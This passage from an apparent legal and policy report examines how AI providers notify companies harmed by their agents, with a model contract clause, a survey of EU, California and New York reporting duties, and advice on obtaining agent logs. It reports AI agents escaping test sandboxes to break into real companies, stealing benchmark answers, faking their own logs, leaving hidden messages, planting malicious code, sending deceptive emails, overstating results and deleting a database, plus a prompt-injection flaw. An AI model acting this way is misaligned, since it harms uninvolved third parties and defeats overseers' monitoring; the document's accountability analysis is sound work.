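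Notification failed more plainly in the case of RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. OpenAI could not have warned anyone before then. A supplier that sees strange automated traffic therefore should not rule out a provider just because it hasn't called. The supplier can send the evidence to the large providers and ask each to search its records.

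OpenAI moves much faster when it has a software flaw to report. On July 5 it discovered that agents had taken control of a package-storage program on its internal network, and the next day it told JFrog, the program's developer, about the flaw they had used. OpenAI's disclosure policy covers flaws it finds in other companies' software, including flaws it finds while using that software internally. The security industry has long had settled customs for reporting flaws, but not for telling a company that a provider's agent has been in its systems. Such a notice is also far more likely to lead to a claim for money. Both facts probably slow providers down.

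### When a contractor holds the facts

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reported that a wider search had found a fourth, that all four happened in tests built by Anthropic's partner Irregular, and that Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

Other laboratories had used Irregular too. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27. On July 29 Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website, and OpenAI (2026) made this public on August 4. Meta confirmed an incident that same week. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler had written that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That was fair at the time, but a pattern emerged soon afterward.

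In the incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI, the made-up target of an exercise shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one. The two laboratories' models may have attacked the same site. Irregular could tell whether they had, but neither laboratory could tell from its own records.

In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked the contractor whether other clients had had the same problem. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and that Irregular could not "go into further details". The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether "issues" meant faults in the test environment or undisclosed incidents.

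Irregular may have had decent reasons for declining to answer a reporter. Contractors usually owe their clients confidentiality, and Irregular may have warned everyone concerned in private. But a company that finds an unexplained intrusion in its logs from the spring cannot tell whether to ask Irregular, or which laboratory to ask. Irregular could have disclosed, without naming clients, how many organisations its tests had affected and whether each had been notified.

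A laboratory can argue that the contractor should write the notice because the contractor built the environment and knows which targets were supposed to be fictional. The contractor can reply that the laboratory trained the model and often holds the transcripts. In its account of the Irregular incident, OpenAI wrote that "affected third parties were notified" but did not specify who notified them. Duplicate notices do no harm, so whoever learns of an incident first should tell the affected party directly, and the laboratory should remain responsible for making sure that happens.

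Passing a warning from one organization to another takes time even when everyone behaves well. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, noticed unusual data transfers during one of its tests on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on August 3. OpenAI's model accounted for only two of the 19 events, and neither had much effect. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted more harmfully in the institute's tests. According to Martin, it planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers. Those developers needed a warning within hours, even if the institute and the laboratories still had matters to settle among themselves. OpenAI has since promised clearer notification procedures for outside tests.

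### Which events deserve a notice

Providers cannot notify everyone whose systems an agent touches. Axios reported in September 2026 that tens of thousands of incidents were under review. One of Anthropic's research models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a single company's application. A duty to notify the owner of every scanned system would have required about 9,000 notices for one intrusion, nearly all to people whose systems strangers scan every day.

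When a provider over-reports, each recipient has to work out whether the notice matters, and a small company may pay a consultant to do it. After several harmless notices, staff stop reading them closely and may miss a serious one. Writing thousands of letters about failed scans also takes engineers away from tracing stolen credentials.

Providers already sort events by severity. OpenAI distinguished between the compromise of a whole platform, access to single accounts, and the use of public tools such as screenshot services, and promised to notify the owners of services where its agents had entered accounts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions faults in test environments that models exploited without compromising anything outside, so no outside party needs to be notified of them.

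Severity is not quite the right test, though. By any technical measure the false tip in Philadelphia was trivial, yet the police plainly wanted to know, and with good reason: a false tip that got through could waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on somebody. A better test is whether the recipient would do anything differently after reading the notice. That points to individual notices in these cases:

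- The agent used a credential that belonged to someone else, or copied one.
- It ran code on a system, changed data there or read data that was not public.
- It gave false information to people who might act on it.
- It left something behind that still works, such as an account, a package or an open route into a network.

Failed attempts and ordinary scans can go into a regular summary that any site owner can search. This would partly meet a demand from Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, who wants laboratories to release more data whenever their agents "interact with or affect third-party systems". That criterion is too broad for deciding when to send individual letters, but it suits a public database.

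The provider will still judge its own conduct, and it has an interest in finding that an event didn't require notification. The rule should therefore be to notify in doubtful cases. If a provider can't tell whether an agent read a company's private data, the company often can from its own logs.

### When an attacker used the model

A provider that finds criminals or spies using its model may learn of an attack before the victims do. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and breached a small number of them. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, about two months before disclosing it publicly. It says that in the ten days after detection it banned accounts, informed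 the authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate".

That order served the targets well, because the provider told them privately while they could still act and published its account once doing so could no longer tip off the attackers. But "as appropriate" leaves unclear whether the provider notified all 30 targets or only those the attackers had breached. An organisation that blocked the attempt would also want to know, since a state-backed group that has picked a target may well try again.

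A provider's notice in these cases may be inaccurate because the provider sees what the attacker and the model wrote to each other, and the model may be wrong. Anthropic reported that Claude had often overstated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. The provider should therefore state in the notice whether it confirmed an intrusion or is repeating the model's account. The recipient should check for an intrusion in either case.

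The company also has less to bargain with here. The provider did not launch the attack and may be cooperating with police who want it to stay silent for a while. The company can reasonably ask for a list of its own systems that appear in the attacker's sessions, which the provider can hand over without identifying the attacker.

### What the law and ordinary contracts require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the clearest duty to notify another company. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 33(2), a processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach must tell the controller "without undue delay". The processor must do this without first assessing how serious the breach is, because that is the controller's job. A processor that ignores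 the duty risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The article doesn't set a deadline in hours. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, recommends that the processor notify promptly and send further details in stages, so European practice already favours early, incomplete notice. Prompt notice matters to the customer partly because it may have to report to a regulator itself.

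Under the GDPR, a business that sends its customers' data to an AI model is usually the controller, and the model provider is its processor. The GDPR requires a contract between them, and the provider's standard data-processing terms normally repeat the GDPR's duty to notify the controller of a breach. If someone steals that data from the provider's servers, the business can cite both the law and the contract.

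Agent incidents often fall outside this arrangement. The duty covers only personal data that the provider handles for the customer. When a customer's agent deletes a database on a hosting company's servers, the model provider may never have held that database. Stolen source code or a hijacked server may involve no personal data at all. The article also applies only once the processor is aware of a breach, and late discovery was the main problem in the incidents above.

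An affected third party has even less right to be notified. Hugging Face had not hired OpenAI to handle its users' data, so OpenAI was not its processor when the agents broke in, and Article 33(2) of the GDPR did not entitle Hugging Face to notice from OpenAI. Another GDPR article requires controllers to warn individuals when a breach puts them at high risk, but it doesn't require them to warn companies. California's breach law, like Article 33(2), assumes an existing relationship. It requires a business that maintains personal information for someone else to notify the owner of that information immediately after a breach.

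A model provider that holds an account with a code registry, data platform or hosting company has accepted that company's terms of service. Those terms could require account holders to report any unauthorised access by software under their control, but few companies seem to use them this way. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face could have had such a rule. The rule would have given Hugging Face a contractual right to the facts from July 20 onward, though it would not have made OpenAI notice the intrusion any sooner.

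### A model notice clause

The clause below is for a contract between a model provider and a business customer. It covers incidents caused by either party's agents. A provider that failed to check for an incident is treated as having known about it.

> **Notice of agent security incidents**
>
> 1. The Provider shall notify the Customer's security contact within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that an agent running on the Provider's models has entered, changed, copied data from or acted through the Customer's systems or accounts without authorisation. This applies no matter who operated the agent.
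>
> 2. The first notice shall give, so far as the Provider knows: the systems and accounts affected; the times of the first and last activity; the credentials the agent held or could have read; the location of any copied data; anything the agent left in place; a technical contact; and what the Provider has not yet established.
>
> 3. The Provider shall not delay the first notice to complete its investigation. It shall send an update at least every three days until it has answered the open questions or explained why it cannot.
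>
> 4. The Provider shall review, within seven days, the records of every test or training run in which its own agents could reach the internet. If a competent reviewer would have found the incident in those records, the period in paragraph 1 starts no later than the end of those seven days.
>
> 5. The Provider shall require each contractor that tests its models to notify both the Provider and the affected party within the period in paragraph 1. A contractor's notice does not release the Provider from its own duty.
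>
> 6. A notice under this clause is not an admission of liability. The Customer may share it with its insurers, advisers, regulators and affected customers.

A provider will probably accept the list of contents readily, since it asks for little. Paragraph 4 will meet the most resistance because it penalizes the provider for not checking its test records. The provider can object that it runs too many tests for people to read the records, but Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in its wider review, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now run automated monitors, so the work is feasible. A customer that can't get a seven-day deadline might settle for thirty days, which would still have revealed Anthropic's earliest incident by the end of May.

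The provider may also object to reporting on other customers' agents, whose activity it has promised to keep confidential. The contract can resolve this by letting the provider withhold the other customer's identity while still describing what happened to the notified company's systems. If a provider stores no records for certain customers, it can't report incidents it didn't see, and the contract should say so.

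A small customer may be unable to negotiate any of this. Its best fallback is to ask in writing which incidents the provider would report, to whom and how quickly, and to keep the answer. A supplier can put a shorter version in its terms of service: "If software under your control gains access to our systems or our users' accounts without authorisation, you must tell our security team within 24 hours of learning of it and identify the accounts and credentials involved."

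## Reports to regulators and industry bodies

A company notified of an incident may still want the provider to report it to an authority. A filed report records the provider's account on a known date, so later changes to that account are easy to spot. For example, OpenAI's August description of its agents' activity on Hugging Face in May left out much of what an outside researcher later found, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing information OpenAI already knew.

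An authority can also demand answers that an injured company can only request. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request information about general-purpose models, obtain access to them and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An authority that receives reports from several sources may also notice that the same agent has harmed several companies, and can warn others.

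In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) give the general case for compulsory reporting, which is that AI companies know far more about their technology than governments do and may prefer not to disclose its failures. They also show that current laws require little reporting, so an injured company that tells a provider it must report an incident will often be wrong.

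### The duties in December 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | European AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days at most, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | No | No, postponed |
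| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, any suitable authority | No | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, any suitable authority | No | From January 1, 2027 |
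| US securities rules | Cyber incident that a listed company judges material to itself | Four business days after that judgment | Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes | Yes |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Serious cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | No | No, final rule awaiting approval |

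The first four rules put the duty on whoever makes the AI. The last two put it on the company whose systems suffered the incident, which is often the injured company.

### Europe

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and has made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one of lawyers' usual reasons for delay, although the firm is not sure the principle will hold in practice.

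The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes secrets but causes no other damage does not clearly fit any of these categories.

The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, is more useful to a hacked company. It gives providers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the period begins once a provider reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. Providers can add the cause later, because they update the report at least every four weeks and file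 a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

OpenAI has signed the Code, according to interface, a European think tank. Interface expects that providers who comply another way may face closer scrutiny. The Code still leaves providers some discretion. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code doesn't answer.

Article 73 contains a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. It could apply if a customer's agent caused harm while doing one of those jobs. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

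### California and New York

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results.
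- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

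An agent that wipes a company's database triggers no reporting duty unless somebody is hurt or the loss is enormous. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the PocketOS incident. It would not have required Cursor, which built the agent, to report even a worse accident unless Cursor had trained a frontier model itself.

A required report can be very short. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. OpenAI's first public post about Hugging Face gave more information than the form asks for.

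SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. A provider that takes a model's escape from a test seriously might discuss it there, even if the escape did not have to be reported by itself. The state must restrict these summaries to staff who need them, so a company harmed by the escape would not learn about it from the summary.

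New York copied the definition word for word, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to report within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act creates no right for anyone else to sue over a missing report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the starting date as January 1, 2027 and notes that the new office can make rules. The office might use that power to ask for fuller reports, but it probably could not change the statutory definition. Illinois has adopted the same definition in its SB 315, so both states' laws now share the gaps it leaves in California's.

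### US federal rules

A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires a listed company that suffers a material cyber incident to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect in a public filing. This is the only one of the six duties in the table that produces a document an injured company can simply read. But an incident is material only if it matters to the filer's own investors, so an AI provider whose agent ruins a small firm has nothing to file if the provider's own systems and finances are unaffected.

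Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies to report incidents "when they become victims". The provider of a model that attacks somebody else would therefore not have to report the attack. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent a draft to the White House on October 1, 2026. The draft was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). It is not public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, also from Wiley, lists which companies the rule will cover among the issues still open to lobbying. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

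Under the GDPR, a data controller has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This duty can fall on the injured company even when a provider's agent was the sole cause of the breach.

### Was a report due after the Hugging Face intrusion?

Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident are easy to rule out, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury and Hugging Face's losses were far below $1 billion. The fourth category, deception, is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena analyzed it in detail in July, when much less was known.

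The two lawyers first asked whether the agents had used deception against OpenAI. At the time there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide anything, and the lawyers thought the models might simply have used every available means to finish the task. METR later found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log looks a lot like deception, although the law also requires that the deception serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

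The law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, a narrower exemption than some press accounts suggest. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But ExploitGym measures hacking ability, and OpenAI did not set out to learn whether its agents would falsify records. Arnold and Llerena also thought the incident arguably fell outside the exemption.

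The remaining condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the one they considered hardest to satisfy. The harm was modest, since the agents stole test answers and caused nothing close to 50 casualties. But the law's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* describes this as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish without human direction. If such a case doesn't show an increased risk, it is hard to think of an incident with so little harm that would.

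California's officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cyber incident. Snow spoke before METR published its findings, so his answer should be reconsidered. But a provider that relied on the office's view is unlikely to face a penalty. The fairest conclusion is that a report was arguably due but the state did not want one. If the law had clearly applied, OpenAI would have had to report by August 4, counting from the day it linked its agents to the attack.

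New York's law would have led to the same argument with a deadline of July 23, but it was not yet in force.

Europe's rules come closest to having required a report. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and the agents had compromised production systems at another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. "Serious cybersecurity breach" is a natural description of these events, and the Code's five-day reporting period would have ended on July 25.

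OpenAI would have had two decent arguments against having to report. The AI Act does not cover research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and the unreleased model was the main driver of the intrusion. The Act's definition of a serious incident also requires serious harm of the kinds it lists, regardless of the headings the Code uses for its reporting deadlines. A cautious signatory would still have filed a report, since filing is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI may have done so. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but those authorities have not been publicly named. If OpenAI did not file, the Commission could have done little in July, because its enforcement powers began only on August 2.

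None of the other rules required a report from OpenAI. Its test agents were not a high-risk system, and the duties for such systems do not yet apply. Neither company appears to have had listed shares in July, so disclosure rules for listed companies would not have applied. CIRCIA was not in force. If its rule had been final, both companies might have had to consider whether they were victims, because the agents also broke into OpenAI's network.

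### What the injured company can see and file

An injured company has no right to see the provider's report under any of the AI laws. California exempts the reports from its public records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the list does not include companies. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so a company probably could not recognise its own incident in it. New York's equivalent starts a year later.

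A provider will describe a security hole more frankly if its report is confidential, so that competitors and attackers cannot request it. Arnold and Llerena accept this, but they want governments to have the power to pass information to vulnerable companies where appropriate. That seems a sensible compromise, since the owner of a breached system can act on details that would be of little use in a government archive.

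Asking the provider for its copy of the report is simpler than requesting it from the state. Public-records exemptions limit what the state must release, but they do not forbid a provider to share its own copy. A customer can include this term in its contract: "The Provider shall give the Customer a copy of any report it files with an authority about an incident affecting the Customer's systems, with other parties' confidential information removed." An affected third party can ask by letter. Even if the provider refuses, the third party learns either that a report exists or that the provider prefers not to say whether one does.

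The injured company can also file a report, because California and New York both require a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. Each state must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. The person filing must also explain why the incident qualifies, which for the deception category requires knowing what the model did inside the provider's network. Hugging Face could not have written that explanation on July 16, when it did not know whose model had attacked it, but by September it could have quoted METR.

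CISA takes voluntary reports from any organisation, and Mascellino notes that a federal programme can protect the information in them from disclosure. On the agency's new web form, released on November 9, users indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. None of these categories fits a laboratory's test gone wrong well, so a company reporting such a test should name the provider and the model in its own words. In Europe, a company that builds its product on a provider's model can complain to the AI Office that the provider has broken the Act. Other companies can complain to a national authority.

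Filing a report is worthwhile even when nobody replies. The company that files gets a dated record of what it knew, which its insurer may want, and the authority can compare the report with the provider's version. The main risk is that the report also records the company's own mistakes. The company should report only what its logs show and not guess about blame.

### Pressure for broader duties

The morning after OpenAI's admission, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who wanted "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" and independent testing. In California, compliance is in doubt as well as the definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state so rarely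 expects a report that it has no easy way to notice when one is missing.

In a post on August 21, OpenAI urged California to pass a stronger law. It wanted the state to require better security during development, and monitoring of new models during training and testing to catch incidents such as break-ins. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could be a "moat" for OpenAI because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. He added that the protections might still be needed.

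Better monitoring would help reduce late discovery, which caused most of the delays in notifying victims. It would not by itself get incidents reported to regulators or industry bodies, because that requires changing the definition of a reportable incident.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event gives the government new information about risk, for example because it was unexpected or exposed a security failure. They argue that present laws wrongly require a developer to report only after it knows whether its model was deceptive and dangerous, which is what the report is meant to find out. When a full account would distract from repairs, they suggest sending a brief notice first and the details later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

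California could lower its reporting threshold considerably before a state agency had too many reports to read, which is the Office of Emergency Services' reasonable concern. It could require providers to report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's non-public systems. That rule would have covered the incidents at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Anthropic's models entered, but it would exclude failed scans. Engineers can check whether an agent gained such access, whereas a test based on novelty requires the provider to judge what would surprise the government.

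### What voluntary channels deliver

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The forum is the right place to warn that a contractor's fictional targets share names with real websites, a warning that would have been useful to several laboratories this spring. A company harmed in an incident benefits only indirectly, because it is not a member and does not see the shared information.

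Banks, hospitals, technology companies and others run sector sharing centres, known as ISACs, to exchange technical signs of an attack, usually with limits on who may pass the information on. Such signs can help solve a case. In July, for example, an outside account that both Hugging Face and OpenAI had found helped solve one. A company that posts an account name or server address to its sharing centre may find other victims whose logs match. Several companies with matching logs are harder for a provider to ignore, although the centre cannot make the provider answer.

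Public incident databases add little information to press coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry for the intrusion, for example, collects news stories from the Guardian, Reuters, Wired and others, and contains no facts beyond what reporters had already found. Companies can cite the entry, and researchers can use it to count cases.

A database can also add errors. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), "no customer data was stolen". But on the day OpenAI admitted its involvement, The Record reported that Hugging Face was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer or partner data. The OECD's monitor also classifies the event as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Anyone who took that label for a legal finding would conclude that OpenAI had two days to report to Brussels, but the Act sets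 that deadline only for serious and irreversible disruptions. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views. An injured company should check its entry and send corrections, because journalists and insurers will find it.

### The August 2026 appeal for stronger defences

In August 2026, more than 100 organisations joined an appeal for stronger cyber defences. It is fair to object that asking potential victims to prepare shifts the burden away from model providers. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, yet it had to clean up afterwards. It is also wasteful for thousands of small companies to prepare separately for an accident that one laboratory could have prevented by monitoring its own agents.

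Duties on providers do not reach every attacker. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a provider monitoring it, and Hugging Face at first thought its attacker might have done so. A criminal could have exploited the same flaws in Hugging Face's software just as easily, and would not have offered to help with the forensics afterwards. A company that waits for legislation before fixing such flaws is taking a foolish risk.

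This is a good argument for stronger defences, but it doesn't excuse a provider whose own agents do the damage. Defenders also need providers to tell them what agents have started doing, such as leaving messages for one another, because providers usually see it first. Butera, a CISA official whom Mascellino quotes, said of reports from hacked organisations that "one organization's detection is another's protection". The same applies to what a provider detects in its own tests, which at present it is usually allowed to keep to itself.

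## Obtaining the agent's logs and transcripts

A provider can notify the company its agent harmed and file every report the law requires, without showing anyone the agent's records. The company needs those records to check the provider's account of what happened, but the most useful ones are usually on someone else's computers.

### Who holds which record

| Record | Usual holder | What it shows | What it leaves out |
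|---|---|---|---|
| Server and account logs | The injured company | Which systems and files the agent reached, when, and with whose credentials | Who ran the agent, what its instructions were, where copied data went next |
| Deployment records | The deployer | The user's request, standing instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls, human approvals | The model's training, and often the full reasoning text |
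| Trace | The provider for its own agents; otherwise split between provider and deployer | Every step in order, including failed attempts and actions against other companies | Anything the agent did while recording was off or broken |
| Reasoning text within the trace | The provider | What the agent appeared to be trying to do | Any part of the model's processing that it did not write out |
| Model and training records | The provider | The exact version, later changes, and whether training rewarded similar behaviour | The events of the particular incident |

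Many providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning text, so even a deployer that keeps careful logs may lack the original. The original matters because, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), an agent's intent often appears in its reasoning before it shows in any outside action.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The provider can inspect the training data and traces the behaviour, with high confidence, to poisoned examples. The firm has prompts and logs, so it can reconstruct the assistant's steps but can't look inside the model. An outside regulator sees little more than the harmful outputs, so it can show a pattern but not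 the cause. It later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the first party affected to obtain. They also found no standard procedure for providers to hand over evidence, so each injured company has to negotiate its own. Such a company can start with its own server logs, which the regulator in the example did not have.

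### What only the provider's records can show

Hugging Face's own logs did not record the agents' assignments, which help explain the attack. Agents given apparently impossible tasks had looked for another way to pass the test. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

OpenAI's records also contain evidence of the agents' motive, although people who have read them describe it differently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored. OpenAI's report describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. To work out which of its files the agents would have wanted, a company needs to know which account is right, and it can't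 tell that from a list of downloads.

The transcripts also showed that activity had fallen a long way before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Many of the roughly 700 agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment around 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended their runs. With only its own logs, Hugging Face could easily have credited its defences with the whole drop.

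A company can close the entry point an agent used without most of the agent's logs and transcripts. It needs the fuller record to argue about fault or work out what a similar agent might target next.

### The framework of Ezell and colleagues

Which records to request depends on what might have gone wrong. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups and match them to the evidence that could confirm them:

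- System factors are in place before the agent starts work. They include its training data and methods, its standing instructions, and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular job. The task may be unclear, a tool may give more access than the job needs, or a webpage may contain planted instructions.
- Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that agents think as people do.

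One incident can involve cognitive errors, contextual factors and system factors. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, its wrong guess was a cognitive error, the access key with full permissions was a contextual factor, and the missing approval step was arguably a system factor. Each firm involved could blame a different factor, which is a good reason to collect evidence on all three.

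Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Public advisories described the flaw but did not say whether Copilot had failed to recognise the email's hidden instructions as an attack or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and a record of changes to Copilot's defences. Without these, outsiders cannot properly judge whether the repair was adequate.

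The framework recommends a fairly modest incident report. The report should identify the exact model and system version, link to public documentation, and give any non-sensitive settings. It should also describe each tool the agent used, including what the tool let the agent do and whether it required a login. It can include redacted logs.

Developers and deployers should keep much more in case an investigator asks:

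- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session labels;
- internal documentation and a log of changes for each model version;
- for each tool, what the agent attempted, what came back, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after.

For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues also want secure programmes that let investigators run the same model version in the same set-up. Such access may conflict with containment. OpenAI locked down the research model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion, so Wijk and colleagues could not question it or rerun it. The lockdown was surely right, but it left the existing transcripts as the main evidence of how the model behaves.

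### What later work adds

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to extend this kind of record-keeping to attacks on agents. It proposes logging everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, because an attacker can plant something there that takes effect much later. It also proposes recording who delegated each task, whose identity the agent used for each tool call, and what agents told one another. The Hugging Face case supports recording what agents tell one another, since one agent there took another's go-ahead as permission.

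Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish an agent's designed autonomy from its autonomy in practice. For example, an agent may be required to seek approval from a user who approves everything without reading it. A log of approvals might show this, but the provider's description of the product would not.

The paper's most useful point for an injured company is that a firm can log far more than it discloses. The paper warns that an attacker might provoke an incident just to force a company's secrets into a report. A company can therefore ask a provider to keep everything now and settle later who may see it.

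### A worked request

Larkfield Parts is an invented company that sells tractor parts online. On November 12, 2026, a model provider tells Larkfield that one of its test agents used a Larkfield employee's exposed access key two days earlier. Larkfield's logs confirm that someone using that key exported part of its customer database between 14:05 and 17:40 UTC. Larkfield replies the same day:

> **Request to preserve records**
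>
> You told us today that an agent running on your model entered our systems on November 10. Please keep all records related to this activity or to any earlier contact with our systems, from May 12, 2026 onward, until we agree in writing that you may delete them. These include the agent's instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results, its messages to and from other agents, any data it copied, your monitoring alerts, and the exact model version and settings. Please suspend automatic deletion today, copy the records on any affected machine before you wipe or rebuild it, and pass this request to any contractor or customer that holds part of the record. By the end of tomorrow, please confirm that you have done this, name the person responsible, and tell us which relevant records you have already deleted or never kept. We will send a separate list of the records we need to see. Complying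 with this request is not an admission of liability.

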